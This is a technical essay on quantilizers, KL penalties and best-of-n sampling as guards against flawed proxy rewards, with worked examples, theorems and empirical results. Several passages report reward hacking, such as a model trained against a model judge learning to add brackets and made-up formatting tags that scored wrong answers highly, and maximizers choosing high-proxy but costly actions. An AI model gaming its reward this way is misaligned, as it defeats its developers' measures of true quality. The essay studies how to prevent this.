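An agent may stay close to its usual behaviour because finding something better takes effort. On this view, the KL divergence measures the effort of turning the default distribution γ into a chosen distribution p, and β is the utility lost per unit of effort. The agent has no doubts about its utility function and is mild only because searching further would take too much effort.

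### The price of a nat

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) starts from the physics of compressing a gas. If a piston confines a single gas molecule to a fraction f of its box at constant temperature, the work required is proportional to ln(1/f), so quartering the volume takes twice as much work as halving it.

They then put three conditions on the cost of narrowing down any set of possibilities. The cost must depend only on the probability of the possibilities that remain, it must be higher when that probability is lower, and the costs of successive stages must add up to the total. The only cost that meets all three conditions is β ln(1/probability) for some positive β.

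Natural logarithms measure information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so β is the cost of one nat in units of utility. In the four-action example, singling out Bizarre takes ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent that leaves its choice partly open uses less information, KL(p‖γ) nats, at a cost of β × KL(p‖γ). At β = 1, it uses 1.19 nats and raises its average proxy utility from 0.73 to 2.63. Ortega and Braun call utility minus the cost of information a free energy, after the physical quantity that measures how much work a system can do. This is the KL-regularized objective, so p* again maximizes it.

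An old objection to theories of this kind is that weighing utility against the cost of thinking is a harder problem than maximizing utility alone, and solving it also takes thought. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by supposing that the agent never reasons about its limits. It searches for the best action until its resources run out, and only an outside observer describes its choices as a trade-off. Ortega and Lee also start from interrupted planning before they introduce their adversary.

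### How many draws the softmax policy needs

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe the effort as a search. The agent samples from p* as in the Bayesian reading, by drawing actions from γ and keeping each with its success probability. The average number of draws for each action kept is

exp((U_max − V)/β), where V = β ln E_γ[exp(U/β)].

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average draws | Probability of Bizarre |
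|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.16 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 1 | 1.19 | 35 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 4.18 | 94 | 94% |

These are averages. To be 99% sure of accepting something at β = 1, the agent has to allow for 161 draws.

The number of options alone doesn't determine how many draws the agent needs. If Clever were split into a thousand variants that shared its probability and had the same utility, the agent would need no more draws. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million equally likely options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, their formula gives an average of about 19 draws, while a maximizer would have to inspect all million options.

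The average number of draws depends heavily on the range of utilities. If the best answer scores 3 more than V and β is 0.1, the average is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, which is too many to sample from a language model for one answer.

With this sampling method, the average number of draws equals the largest density ratio, for any target distribution p. The KL divergence is a poor measure of the length of this search. At β = 1, the logarithm of the average number of draws is 3.56, three times the KL divergence.

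### Paying by the draw

If cost is logarithmic in the number of draws, going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 adds no more cost than going from one to two. That makes sense if the agent can search in stages. Someone guessing a lock's two digits at random needs about 20 guesses if they can check each digit separately, but about 100 if they can check only the whole combination. Ortega and Braun's second condition requires the costs of successive stages to add up, which suits the case where the digits can be checked separately much better than the case where they can't.

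If the agent can't search in stages, a fixed cost per draw is more natural. Suppose each draw from γ costs 0.1 and the agent can stop at any time. It should accept an action that is worth more than it expects to net by continuing. In the example, it accepts Clever or Bizarre and rejects the other two. One draw in five produces an acceptable action, so the search costs 0.5 on average. The accepted action is worth 2.15 on average, which leaves a net gain of 1.65.

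This agent is the 0.2-quantilizer, and 1.65 is its guarantee against an adversary with k = 0.1. The match is exact because the adversary can take k times the largest density ratio, which is also the cost of the search when each draw costs k. The quantilizer can therefore also be read in terms of an information cost, measured per draw instead of per nat.

### Best-of-n

Developers often fix the number of draws in advance and keep the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let F(a) be the probability that a draw from γ scores no higher than action a, and let G(a) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions tie, best-of-n picks a when every draw scores at most as high as a but not every draw scores lower, so

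p(a) = F(a)ⁿ − G(a)ⁿ.

F(a) − G(a) equals γ(a), and the slope of xⁿ between 0 and 1 is at most n, so p(a) is at most n × γ(a). Taylor's bound on expected cost therefore applies with a factor of n.

The KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues gave a counterexample with two equally likely answers. In that case the true divergence stays below ln 2, or 0.69, for every n, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long answers from a language model, but not for answers to a yes-or-no question.

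Best-of-5 and the 0.2-quantilizer have the same cap on the density ratio and use the same number of draws on average, but they behave differently in the four-action example:

| | Best-of-5 | 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of Bizarre | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Probability of Clever | 0.623 | 0.950 |
| Average proxy utility | 1.79 | 2.15 |
| Largest density ratio | 4.9 | 5 |
| KL divergence | 0.73 | 1.61 |
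| Guaranteed true utility at k = 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.65 |

With probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, none of the five draws comes from the top fifth of γ. Best-of-5 then returns Careful or Routine, whereas the quantilizer keeps drawing until a sample comes from the top fifth. However, best-of-5 never needs more than five draws, and it only has to rank its own samples, without knowing what score marks the top fifth. Its KL divergence is also less than half the quantilizer's, which is an advantage if designers limit KL instead of the largest density ratio.

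Extra draws bring diminishing returns. Ortega and Braun give the example of drawing balls numbered 1 to 10 from an urn and keeping the highest number. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws. They also prove that best-of-n and the softmax policy with β = 1/n become exponentially close as n grows, and so interpret 1/β as a number of samples. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even if the n draws come from a quite different distribution over the same options. This is because both rules choose the top option almost every time when n is large. At n = 5, they can differ greatly.

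### Rational inattention

Economists arrived at the softmax formula by studying attention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people whose actions depend on their observations only through a channel of limited capacity. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the idea to choosing from a list of actions with unknown payoffs. Before choosing, a person can gather any information about the payoffs, at a cost of β per nat of expected reduction in uncertainty. If the person can ask yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, this cost is proportional to the expected number of questions.

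Matějka and McKay proved that, when the payoffs are v, the person takes action a with probability proportional to

γ(a) exp(v(a)/β).

Here γ(a) is the probability of taking a before learning anything, averaged over all the payoffs the person thinks possible. This default comes from the person's own optimal strategy rather than from outside, and it maximizes the average of V over those payoffs.

For example, a traveller can take a train worth 0.5 or a bus that is equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. At β = 0.5, the optimal default gives the bus and the train equal probability. After learning a little about the bus, the traveller takes it 73% of the time when it is fast and 27% of the time when it is slow. If the train were worth more than about 0.72, the traveller would always take it without learning anything about the bus. An optimal default can therefore give an action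 zero probability even if that action is sometimes the best.

The default also handles duplicate actions sensibly. Suppose half of all travellers take the train and half take a red bus, and the company adds an identical blue bus. The ordinary softmax formula, which weights all actions equally, predicts that two thirds will go by bus. Rationally inattentive travellers know that the buses are the same, so half still take the train. A KL-regularized agent gets this right only if γ splits the old bus's probability between the two buses.

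The formula also holds if people have a fixed capacity for processing information, as in Sims's model, instead of a fixed penalty per nat. In that case, β depends on how tight the limit is. With a fixed penalty, doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving β, so the person processes more information and moves further from the default. With a fixed capacity, the same change doesn't affect their behavior.

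The evidence is mixed on whether people's attention has this cost. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review experiments in which people judge how many balls they see. Telling 49 balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but the formula assigns both tasks the same cost because their answers resolve the same amount of uncertainty. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend the formula as a convenient benchmark. They expect it to work best for repeated decisions where people can get information in whatever form they like, and worst for sudden, unfamiliar ones. An AI system's computing costs need not follow the formula either, as the price per draw showed.

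### A limit on bits

One objection to quantilizers is that they amount to an older safety proposal, which is to limit how much an AI can output. According to this argument, a q-quantilizer scores about as well as a perfect optimizer that has to specify its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, or about ten bits for q = 0.001.

Suppose γ assigns a probability of at least about 2⁻ᵇ to any strategy that can be described in b bits. Everything in the top 2⁻ᵇ of γ scores at least as well as the best b-bit strategy, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᵇ matches the optimizer. Conversely, a computer can generate a long list of samples from γ. Roughly one in 2ᵇ belongs to the top 2⁻ᵇ, so the optimizer can select one of these by its position in the list, which takes about b bits. Each direction needs a few extra bits for technical reasons. Doubts about whether limiting an AI's output makes it safe therefore apply to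 quantilizers as well.

The first half of the argument assumes that γ favours strategies with short descriptions, including short programs that no person would run. A base distribution of human behaviour doesn't favour such programs. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their behaviour is like a machine that imitates people while an optimizer supplies two bits to select among the imitations. Those bits can't describe a new plan. If γ consisted of random motor commands instead, the robot would almost always twitch, and q would have to be extremely small for it to make coffee. The factor 1/q would then be too large to offer any protection.

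The argument also concerns only proxy utility, not hidden cost. If the list of samples is fixed, the optimizer may pick the same entry every time, and its density ratio on that action has no useful limit. If the computer instead draws 2ᵇ fresh samples for each decision, a given action a appears among them with probability at most 2ᵇ × γ(a), so the optimizer cannot take it more often than that. This is Taylor's cap with q = 2⁻ᵇ. It holds even if the optimizer pursues goals of its own, as long as it can't influence the samples. With ten bits, the optimizer could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most about one in a thousand.

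The objection is therefore more a restatement of the quantilizer's guarantee than a challenge to it, since the guarantee already allows b bits of selection to multiply the expected cost by up to 2ᵇ. It is still a fair warning against relying on a small number of bits when γ is dangerous.

### Limitation or precaution

The same behaviour can come from limited resources or from distrust of the proxy. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) proved a general link of this kind in economics. They showed that if people choose as if maximizing expected utility plus a nonlinear function of their choice probabilities, their choices are also consistent with those of someone who is averse to ambiguity and unsure of their true utility.

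The two explanations imply different choices of β as computing power grows. If β reflects limits on processing information, it should fall as hardware improves, and an agent without those limits should maximize U. If β reflects possible errors in the proxy, faster search alone is no reason to lower it, though extra computation could justify a smaller β if developers used it to find and correct those errors.

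The two readings also call for different defaults. Under rational inattention, γ should be fitted to the payoffs, because a good default reduces the information the agent has to process. In the four-action example, where the proxy utilities never change, the best default is always to take Bizarre, and the KL penalty is then zero. This removes the protection against hidden costs. Even replacing γ once with the trained agent's own distribution and training again at β = 1 has the same effect as halving β from the start, and raises the probability of Bizarre from 35% to 94%.

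An agent can face both kinds of cost at once, and they add up. Suppose each draw costs 0.2 and the mean hidden cost under γ is 0.1. The agent should then act as if k were 0.3, which makes q = 0.5 the best quantile. As the cost per draw falls to zero, the best q falls only to 0.2, because the hidden cost remains. An agent that was mild only because draws were costly would at that point keep searching until it found Bizarre.

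## Choosing the quantile and the penalty strength

The right q or β depends on how wrong the proxy could be, so choosing either one means choosing the size of an ambiguity set. For a quantilizer, the mean hidden cost under γ determines the best q exactly. The penalty strength β is harder to set because the same β lets an agent move much further from γ in some problems than in others.

### From the mean hidden cost to q

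In Taylor's game, a quantilizer guarantees E_Q[U] − k/q. In the four-action example, the best q always keeps whole actions, so there are only four candidates:

| Mean hidden cost k | Best q | Actions kept | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Below 0.03 | 0.01 | Bizarre | 5 − 100k |
| 0.03 to 0.23 | 0.2 | Bizarre, Clever | 2.15 − 5k |
| 0.23 to 0.73 | 0.5 | Bizarre, Clever, Careful | 1.46 − 2k |
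| Above 0.73 | 1 | All four | 0.73 − k (negative) |

The agent keeps every action whose proxy utility exceeds the guarantee V, and the adversary spends exactly k on cancelling those excesses. Hence

E_γ[max(U − V, 0)] = k.

At V = 2, only Bizarre exceeds V, by 3, so k = 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, the first switching point in the table. Designers with many scored samples from γ can solve this equation for V and set q to the share of samples above V. The best q is therefore k divided by the average excess, meaning the average amount by which the kept actions exceed V. If the scores have an exponential tail, the average excess is the same number s at every V, and q = k/s. With k = 0.1 and s = 2, for example, the agent should sample from the top 5%.

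Underestimating k does more damage than overestimating it. If k is 0.1 but the designers believe it is 0.3, they choose q = 0.5 and get a guarantee of 1.26 instead of 1.65. If they believe it is 0.02, they choose q = 0.01, and their agent can end up with −5.

Designers have to estimate k from samples of true utility, which can easily miss rare errors. Suppose Bizarre has a hidden cost of 10 and the other actions have none. If designers measure the true utility of 100 actions drawn from γ, there is a 37% chance that Bizarre is not among them. They then estimate k as zero, so the agent always takes Bizarre. If designers know that no cost exceeds 10 and find no errors in 100 samples, they can be 95% confident that k is below 0.3, and choose q = 0.5. Without a limit on the largest cost, they can't bound k no matter how many samples without errors they collect.

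Carey extends the guarantee to proxies that sometimes understate true utility, by at most some amount d. Adding d to every hidden cost makes all the costs non-negative and raises their mean to at most k + d. Taylor's bound then applies, so the best q is the one for k + d. With k = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the agent in the example should use q = 0.5 instead of 0.2. If neither the understatement nor the hidden cost has an upper limit, only copying γ has any guarantee. If only the hidden cost has one, Carey proves that the best guarantee comes from either copying γ or always taking the highest-scoring action.

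### Deriving q from held-out data

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the degree of optimization from a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new data like its training data. Designers hold back some examples labelled with true utility, measure the model's error on them, and add a margin for sampling error. They then look for the policy whose worst-case utility is highest across all utility functions that fit the bound.

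Statistical theory can also give a bound without held-out examples, though the model still needs labelled training data. Such bounds are often loose. The essay cites a bound of about 16% on the error of a digit classifier whose actual error is an estimated 1.8%. In Taylor's game with exponential-tailed scores, overestimating k ninefold makes q nine times larger, so an agent that could safely sample from the top 1% would sample from the top 9%. The essay acknowledges that designers would be tempted to bypass a limit like this.

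### Counting corrupt rewards

Designers may know roughly how many rewards are wrong without knowing by how much. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that observes rewards between 0 and 1, of which at most a fraction f are corrupt. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

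The theorem assumes that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward of δ or more. In the worst case, the agent's choices include every corrupt state, and those states are worth nothing. The agent then gets an average true reward of at least

δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)),

which is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and the guarantee is 0.94, whereas a maximizer could get zero.

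The kept share of states is at least √f, or 3.2% here. Taylor's game gives a similar rule. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k = f, the best q is √(2f), or 4.5%.

Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9. The formula gives δ = 0.8. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs:

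| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The recommended threshold did best with four goals and worst with one or two. The theorem's assumption holds only with four goals, because it requires at least five of the 25 tiles to score 0.8 or more. This doesn't explain the differences between thresholds, though, because all the other tiles have a reward of 0.1. All three thresholds therefore select the same tiles, and by the definition, the true rewards should be 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals, whatever δ is. Chance could explain most of the gaps with two or four goals. The gaps with one goal are too large for that, so the program probably didn't follow the definition.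 The experiment is good evidence for choosing randomly among high-scoring states, but weak evidence about where to put the threshold.

The guarantee is also much weaker when an agent has to keep moving to earn reward. Everitt and colleagues define a general version of the quantilizer for that case but call it impractical because it requires evaluating every policy.

### Carey's three tasks

Carey's experiments compared several values of q on the pinball game and two simulated control tasks. In one control task, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In the other, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The quantilizers imitated the best-scoring fraction of 901 recordings of people driving the car and 3,835 of people controlling the robot.

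As in pinball, the quantilizers beat the maximizers on true score in both tasks, but with the car they did somewhat worse than a network that imitated all the recordings. With the robot, q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while larger values made little difference.

These results are nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the theory. Only the pinball proxy satisfies the assumption behind Taylor's guarantee, because the proxies for the car and the robot can understate true utility by any amount. Carey suggests that the robot's quantilizer succeeded because the recordings with the most forward lean also had high true scores. Designers would have needed true scores to discover this, because the proxy scores rose as q fell both for the robot, where a small q helped, and for the car, where it didn't.

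### Bell-shaped errors and the KL penalty

For a KL-regularized agent, designers need to know how the hidden costs are spread out as well as their average. Suppose the costs are normally distributed under γ with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The KL bound on expected cost then becomes, for every positive β,

E_p[c] ≤ β KL(p‖γ) + σ²/(2β).

A large β makes the first term large, and a small β makes the second term large. Their sum is smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), which gives

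E_p[c] ≤ σ√(2 KL).

An agent half a nat from γ can therefore lose at most σ on average, and an agent two nats away at most 2σ. Designers who can tolerate an expected loss of L should keep the divergence below L²/(2σ²).

But σ alone does not lead to a moderate β. If the proxy scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, the agent can gain s√(2 KL) in average proxy utility. When s is larger than σ, this gain exceeds the worst possible loss by an amount that grows with the divergence, so the smallest possible β gives the best guarantee. When s is smaller, copying γ gives the best guarantee.

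The bound also holds for errors whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, so it applies to the four actions. With σ = 1, the KL agent with β = 1 guarantees 2.63 − 1.54 = 1.09, but always taking Bizarre guarantees 1.97. Bizarre does better because the assumption limits the error on a one-in-a-hundred action to 3.03, while Taylor's adversary with k = 0.1 can make it 10. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the bound fails entirely.

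### A penalty or a hard limit

Designers could limit divergence instead of penalizing it, by maximizing E_p[U] subject to KL(p‖γ) ≤ R. The solution has the same form as p*, with β chosen so that the divergence equals R. β is then the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, so a small increase in R raises the best attainable proxy utility by about β times that increase. In the four-action example, β = 1 corresponds to a limit of 1.19 nats. A limit above ln 100 (about 4.61 nats) has no effect, because even an agent that always takes Bizarre satisfies it.

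The correspondence is different in every problem. If scores under γ are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the penalized agent moves to a divergence of

KL = s²/(2β²).

At β = 0.1, a language model would move 0.5 nats from the base model on a prompt where s is 0.1, and 12.5 nats on a prompt where s is 0.5. If the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on both prompts, the worst-case expected loss is 0.1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. With a fixed limit on the KL divergence, it would be the same on both.

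A fixed β is reasonable if large differences in score mean there is more true utility to gain. It is a poor choice if the scores vary widely because the proxy is noisy on that prompt, since the agent then moves furthest from γ where the proxy is least reliable.

Economists distinguish multiplier preferences, which use a penalty, from constraint preferences, which let Nature choose any model within a fixed KL divergence of the person's best guess. The θ of multiplier preferences is then the Lagrange multiplier on that limit. Christensen explains that the two lead to the same behaviour in a given problem but rank options differently.

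Suppose a person with multiplier preferences and θ = $100 bets on Ellsberg's urn B. They evaluate a $100 bet as if the chance of winning were 27%, which is a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from even odds. For a $200 bet, the chance falls to 12%, or 0.33 nats. If the divergence were instead limited to 0.11 nats, the chance would be 27% for both bets. The fixed limit is easier to defend as a description of what the person doesn't know, because the urn's contents don't depend on the size of the bet.

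### Detection error probabilities

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, suggest setting the limit so that the person guards only against models that the available data could not easily rule out. They start with a value of θ, calculate the worst-case model it implies, and ask how often a statistical test would confuse that model with the person's best guess. Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, defines the overall detection error probability as the average of the rates at which the test rejects each model when it is true. At 50%, the data cannot distinguish the models at all. If the error probability is very low, the worst-case model is implausible, and the person should raise θ.

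Anderson and colleagues calculated the probabilities for 200 quarters of economic data, when the worst case shifts average growth by a constant amount. The table gives the shift in standard deviations per quarter, with the KL divergence it implies over the whole record:

| Shift per quarter | KL over 200 quarters | Detection error probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 39% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 24% |
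| 0.20 | 4 | 8% |
| 0.40 | 16 | 0.2% |

In this setting, the detection error probability depends only on the total divergence. A 10% error probability corresponds to 3.3 nats at any sample size, so the permitted divergence per observation is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Anderson and colleagues regard shifts somewhat below 0.2 as hard to detect and shifts of 0.4 as easy to detect, but the exact level is a matter of judgment. The same detection error probability also gives a different θ in each economic model, which is another reason not to reuse one value of θ across problems.

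When the uncertainty is about the world, this method needs no samples of true utility, because the person knows their own utility function. For a flawed proxy, the uncertainty is about utility itself, so designers would have to collect ratings. Suppose people rate actions drawn from γ, and each rating equals the true utility plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. About 20 ratings would be enough to distinguish an accurate proxy from one with the KL adversary's worst-case costs at β = 1, with a detection error probability of 10%. Designers with several hundred ratings that agree with the proxy could therefore justify a smaller β.

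A hidden cost of 10 on Bizarre alone would take about 160 ratings to detect with the same reliability, because most samples don't include Bizarre. The KL adversary is easier to detect because most of its changes are to common actions.

### Limits based on confidence intervals

Distributionally robust optimization chooses the action with the best worst case over a set of probability distributions around an estimate. The size of the set can be based on the estimate's statistical error. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (Aboussalah, 2026) applies this to an investor who knows how volatile stocks are but is unsure of their average return.

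With n years of data, shifting the average return by z standard errors gives a KL divergence of z²/(2n) nats per year. For a 95% confidence interval and a century of American returns, this is about 0.019. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 1 who guards against every model within that limit acts as if their risk aversion were about 1.8. If the same average return came from 18.66 years of data or fewer, the investor would hold no stock, because the confidence interval would include zero excess return.

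This is close to the detection method. Over the whole record, the divergence is z²/2, or 1.92 nats, which corresponds to a detection error probability of 16%.

Aboussalah doesn't need samples of true utility either, because the investor cares about money and historical data show how much stocks earned. A language-model developer has no comparable record of how good answers really were. Estimating the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use to set their coefficient also takes samples of true reward.

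### Measuring where true reward peaks

A developer with a trusted judge could skip the theory and find the best divergence by experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this with a reward model of 6 billion parameters standing in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimized language models against those. As the divergence from the initial model grew, true reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted best were

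- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

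The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The improvement is gone at twice that d, which is four times the best KL divergence. The loss term grows in proportion to KL. Bell-shaped errors can cause a loss of at most σ√(2 KL), which grows more slowly, so they could not produce this curve over a wide enough range, but errors with exponential tails could.

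In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a limit measured for one method doesn't apply to the other. Within reinforcement learning, true reward depended only on the divergence the model had reached, with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. The penalty also produced a larger gap between proxy and true reward, and they set it to zero in their other experiments. They warned that this result could be sensitive to other training settings, and the penalty has done better in later comparisons.

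### The 2026 comparison

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the KL penalty with no penalty and with a penalty on the squared length of the reward gradient. The length of this gradient measures how sharply the average proxy reward changes as training adjusts the model. They argue that very sharp peaks in reward are usually errors.

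They trained small Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of reward: a learned reward model for general instructions, a language model judging answers to school mathematics problems, and an exact check of the same kind of answers. These are the results for models of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Learned reward: win rate | Model as judge: accuracy | Exact check: accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
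| No penalty | 21.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped most where the proxy was easiest to exploit. In a smaller run with a model as judge and no penalty, the trained model learned to add brackets and made-up formatting tags that got high scores for wrong answers. With an exact check, the KL penalty made almost no difference at this size, and in 0.5-billion-parameter models it lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The worst-case reading predicts this, since the penalty has little to protect against when the proxy misses little of the true cost.

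The gradient penalty did better throughout, but developers must also tune its strength. Its theoretical justification assumes that actions are continuous and that the true reward varies smoothly, and neither assumption fits text very well.

Ackermann and colleagues also periodically replaced the reference model with the current model during training. In theory this only lowers the effective β, but it raised one model's win rate on a summarization task from 62.2% to 78.1%, which no single value of β could match. The result evidently depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum, so a β chosen from the formula for p* may not have the expected effect.

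### Current practice

Developers who use learned rewards generally keep a KL penalty, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, but the penalty can be very small. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) trains against a learned reward model with β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues described as a common value.

Many training recipes drop the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. The *Olmo 3* report (2025) calls this common practice and says it allows freer updates without causing over-optimization or instability. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because its model has to learn behaviour that the reference model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed to store a reference model.

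Other developers keep the penalty even in this kind of training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it and corrects a bias in how training estimates the divergence. The correction matters because the same β can have very different effects depending on the estimator. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, two ways of applying the penalty made training more stable than no penalty, while another led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested.

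*Where to Look* (2026) shows how much the penalty strength can matter. Before reinforcement learning, a model that moves through a scene to find a target viewpoint succeeded 24.8% of the time. Its success rate fell to 15.0% after training with β = 0.05, and to 9.4% with the weaker penalty of β = 0.01.

Some penalties that look similar have a different purpose. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses β = 0.04 in its main baseline and reports that training collapses without the penalty when rewards are sparse. This penalty measures divergence from the model that generated the latest batch of answers, not from a fixed γ. It limits the size of each step but not the total drift from the starting model, so it gives no guarantee against hidden costs.

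The units of β also vary. The popular training method group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the original reward units, the penalty strength is then β times that standard deviation. If scores were normally distributed, the agent's best divergence would be 1/(2β²) on every prompt, however much its answers varied in quality. At β = 0.04 this is about 312 nats, far more than the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n. Other settings, such as the number of training steps, therefore probably determine how far the model moves.

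The adversary can give an answer a hidden cost of at most β ln(1/γ(a)), where γ(a) is the answer's probability under the reference model. Suppose a 250-token answer has a probability of e⁻²⁵⁰, or one nat per token. The guarantee then allows for a hidden cost of up to 10 at β = 0.04 and up to 0.25 at β = 0.001, in units of the training reward. At β = 0, the guarantee holds only if the proxy never overstates the value of any answer.

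## What the base distribution must be like

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution γ, which is reassuring only if γ is very safe. Suppose γ causes a disaster that costs one million once in every million choices, so its expected hidden cost is 1. A 0.01-quantilizer may cause the disaster as often as once in ten thousand choices, which raises the expected hidden cost to as much as 100.

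The rate of disasters under γ must therefore be far below q. Quantilizing over whole plans might still achieve a lot within this limit. If people would cause the disaster with only one plan in a trillion, an agent that picks from their best millionth of plans causes it at most once in a million. But designers would struggle to confirm that γ is that safe. To be 95% confident that the rate is below even one in a million, they would need to sample about three million plans without a disaster.

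### Hidden gains and hidden losses

A low average cost under γ is not always enough, because the average may combine large losses with large gains. Carey's robust reward problem extends Taylor's game to hidden costs c that may be negative or have an upper limit, while their average under γ is still at most k. The best strategy depends on the range of c, as the four-action example shows for k = 0.1:

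| Range of the hidden cost c | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---:|
| Never negative, no upper limit | Quantilize, with q = 0.2 | 1.65 |
| At most C, but benefits have no limit | Maximize or copy γ | The larger of 5 − C and 0.63 |
| No limit in either direction | Copy γ | 0.63 |

If the proxy never understates true utility and overstates it by at most C, always taking Bizarre guarantees at least 5 − C, which beats the 0.2-quantilizer whenever C is below 3.35. Quantilizing has an advantage only when rare actions might be disastrous.

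Now suppose costs are at most C but the proxy may miss benefits of any size. Let λ be the agent's smallest density ratio. We can then describe the agent as copying γ with probability λ and otherwise following some other distribution, p′. The adversary gives an enormous hidden benefit to the action with the smallest ratio. This offsets a cost of C on every other action, so the average under γ stays at k. The agent's guarantee is then at most

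λ × (E_γ[U] − k) + (1 − λ) × (E_p′[U] − C).

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the better of copying γ and maximizing. The 0.2-quantilizer never takes Routine, so its λ is zero and it guarantees only 2.15 − C, while the maximizer guarantees 5 − C. With k = 0.1, maximizing is better than copying γ if C is below 4.37.

If the adversary can assign costs and benefits of any size, an agent that departs even slightly from γ has no guarantee. Consider an agent that copies γ except that it takes Clever with probability 0.20 instead of 0.19, and Careful with probability 0.29 instead of 0.30. The adversary can give Clever a cost of 5,263 and Careful a benefit of 3,333. These cancel under γ, but the agent loses 86 on average, and the adversary can make that loss arbitrarily large by scaling up both numbers. Copying γ exactly still guarantees 0.63, but then the agent does no better than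 its demonstrators.

An agent with wide influence could bring about enormous gains or losses that its proxy omits, so designers can't easily rule out the unlimited case. This is easier for a narrow task that people already do nearly well enough, with demonstrations that avoid the dangers the proxy omits. Missed benefits may also be less serious than the theorem suggests, because designers who notice that the agent has stopped doing something valuable can switch the agent off and add the missing benefit to U.

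### Butterfly effects

Taylor worried that ordinary actions might have huge hidden harms and benefits. For example, a phone call can delay someone by a minute and change whom they meet, with effects that spread to events far more important than the call. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Suppose each action eventually causes a hidden gain or loss of 1,000, and the two are equally common under γ. The gains and losses cancel, so copying γ does no harm on average. But Taylor's bound counts only the losses, which average 500 per action under γ. The top tenth of actions could all be harmful, and a 0.1-quantilizer would then lose 1,000 every time.

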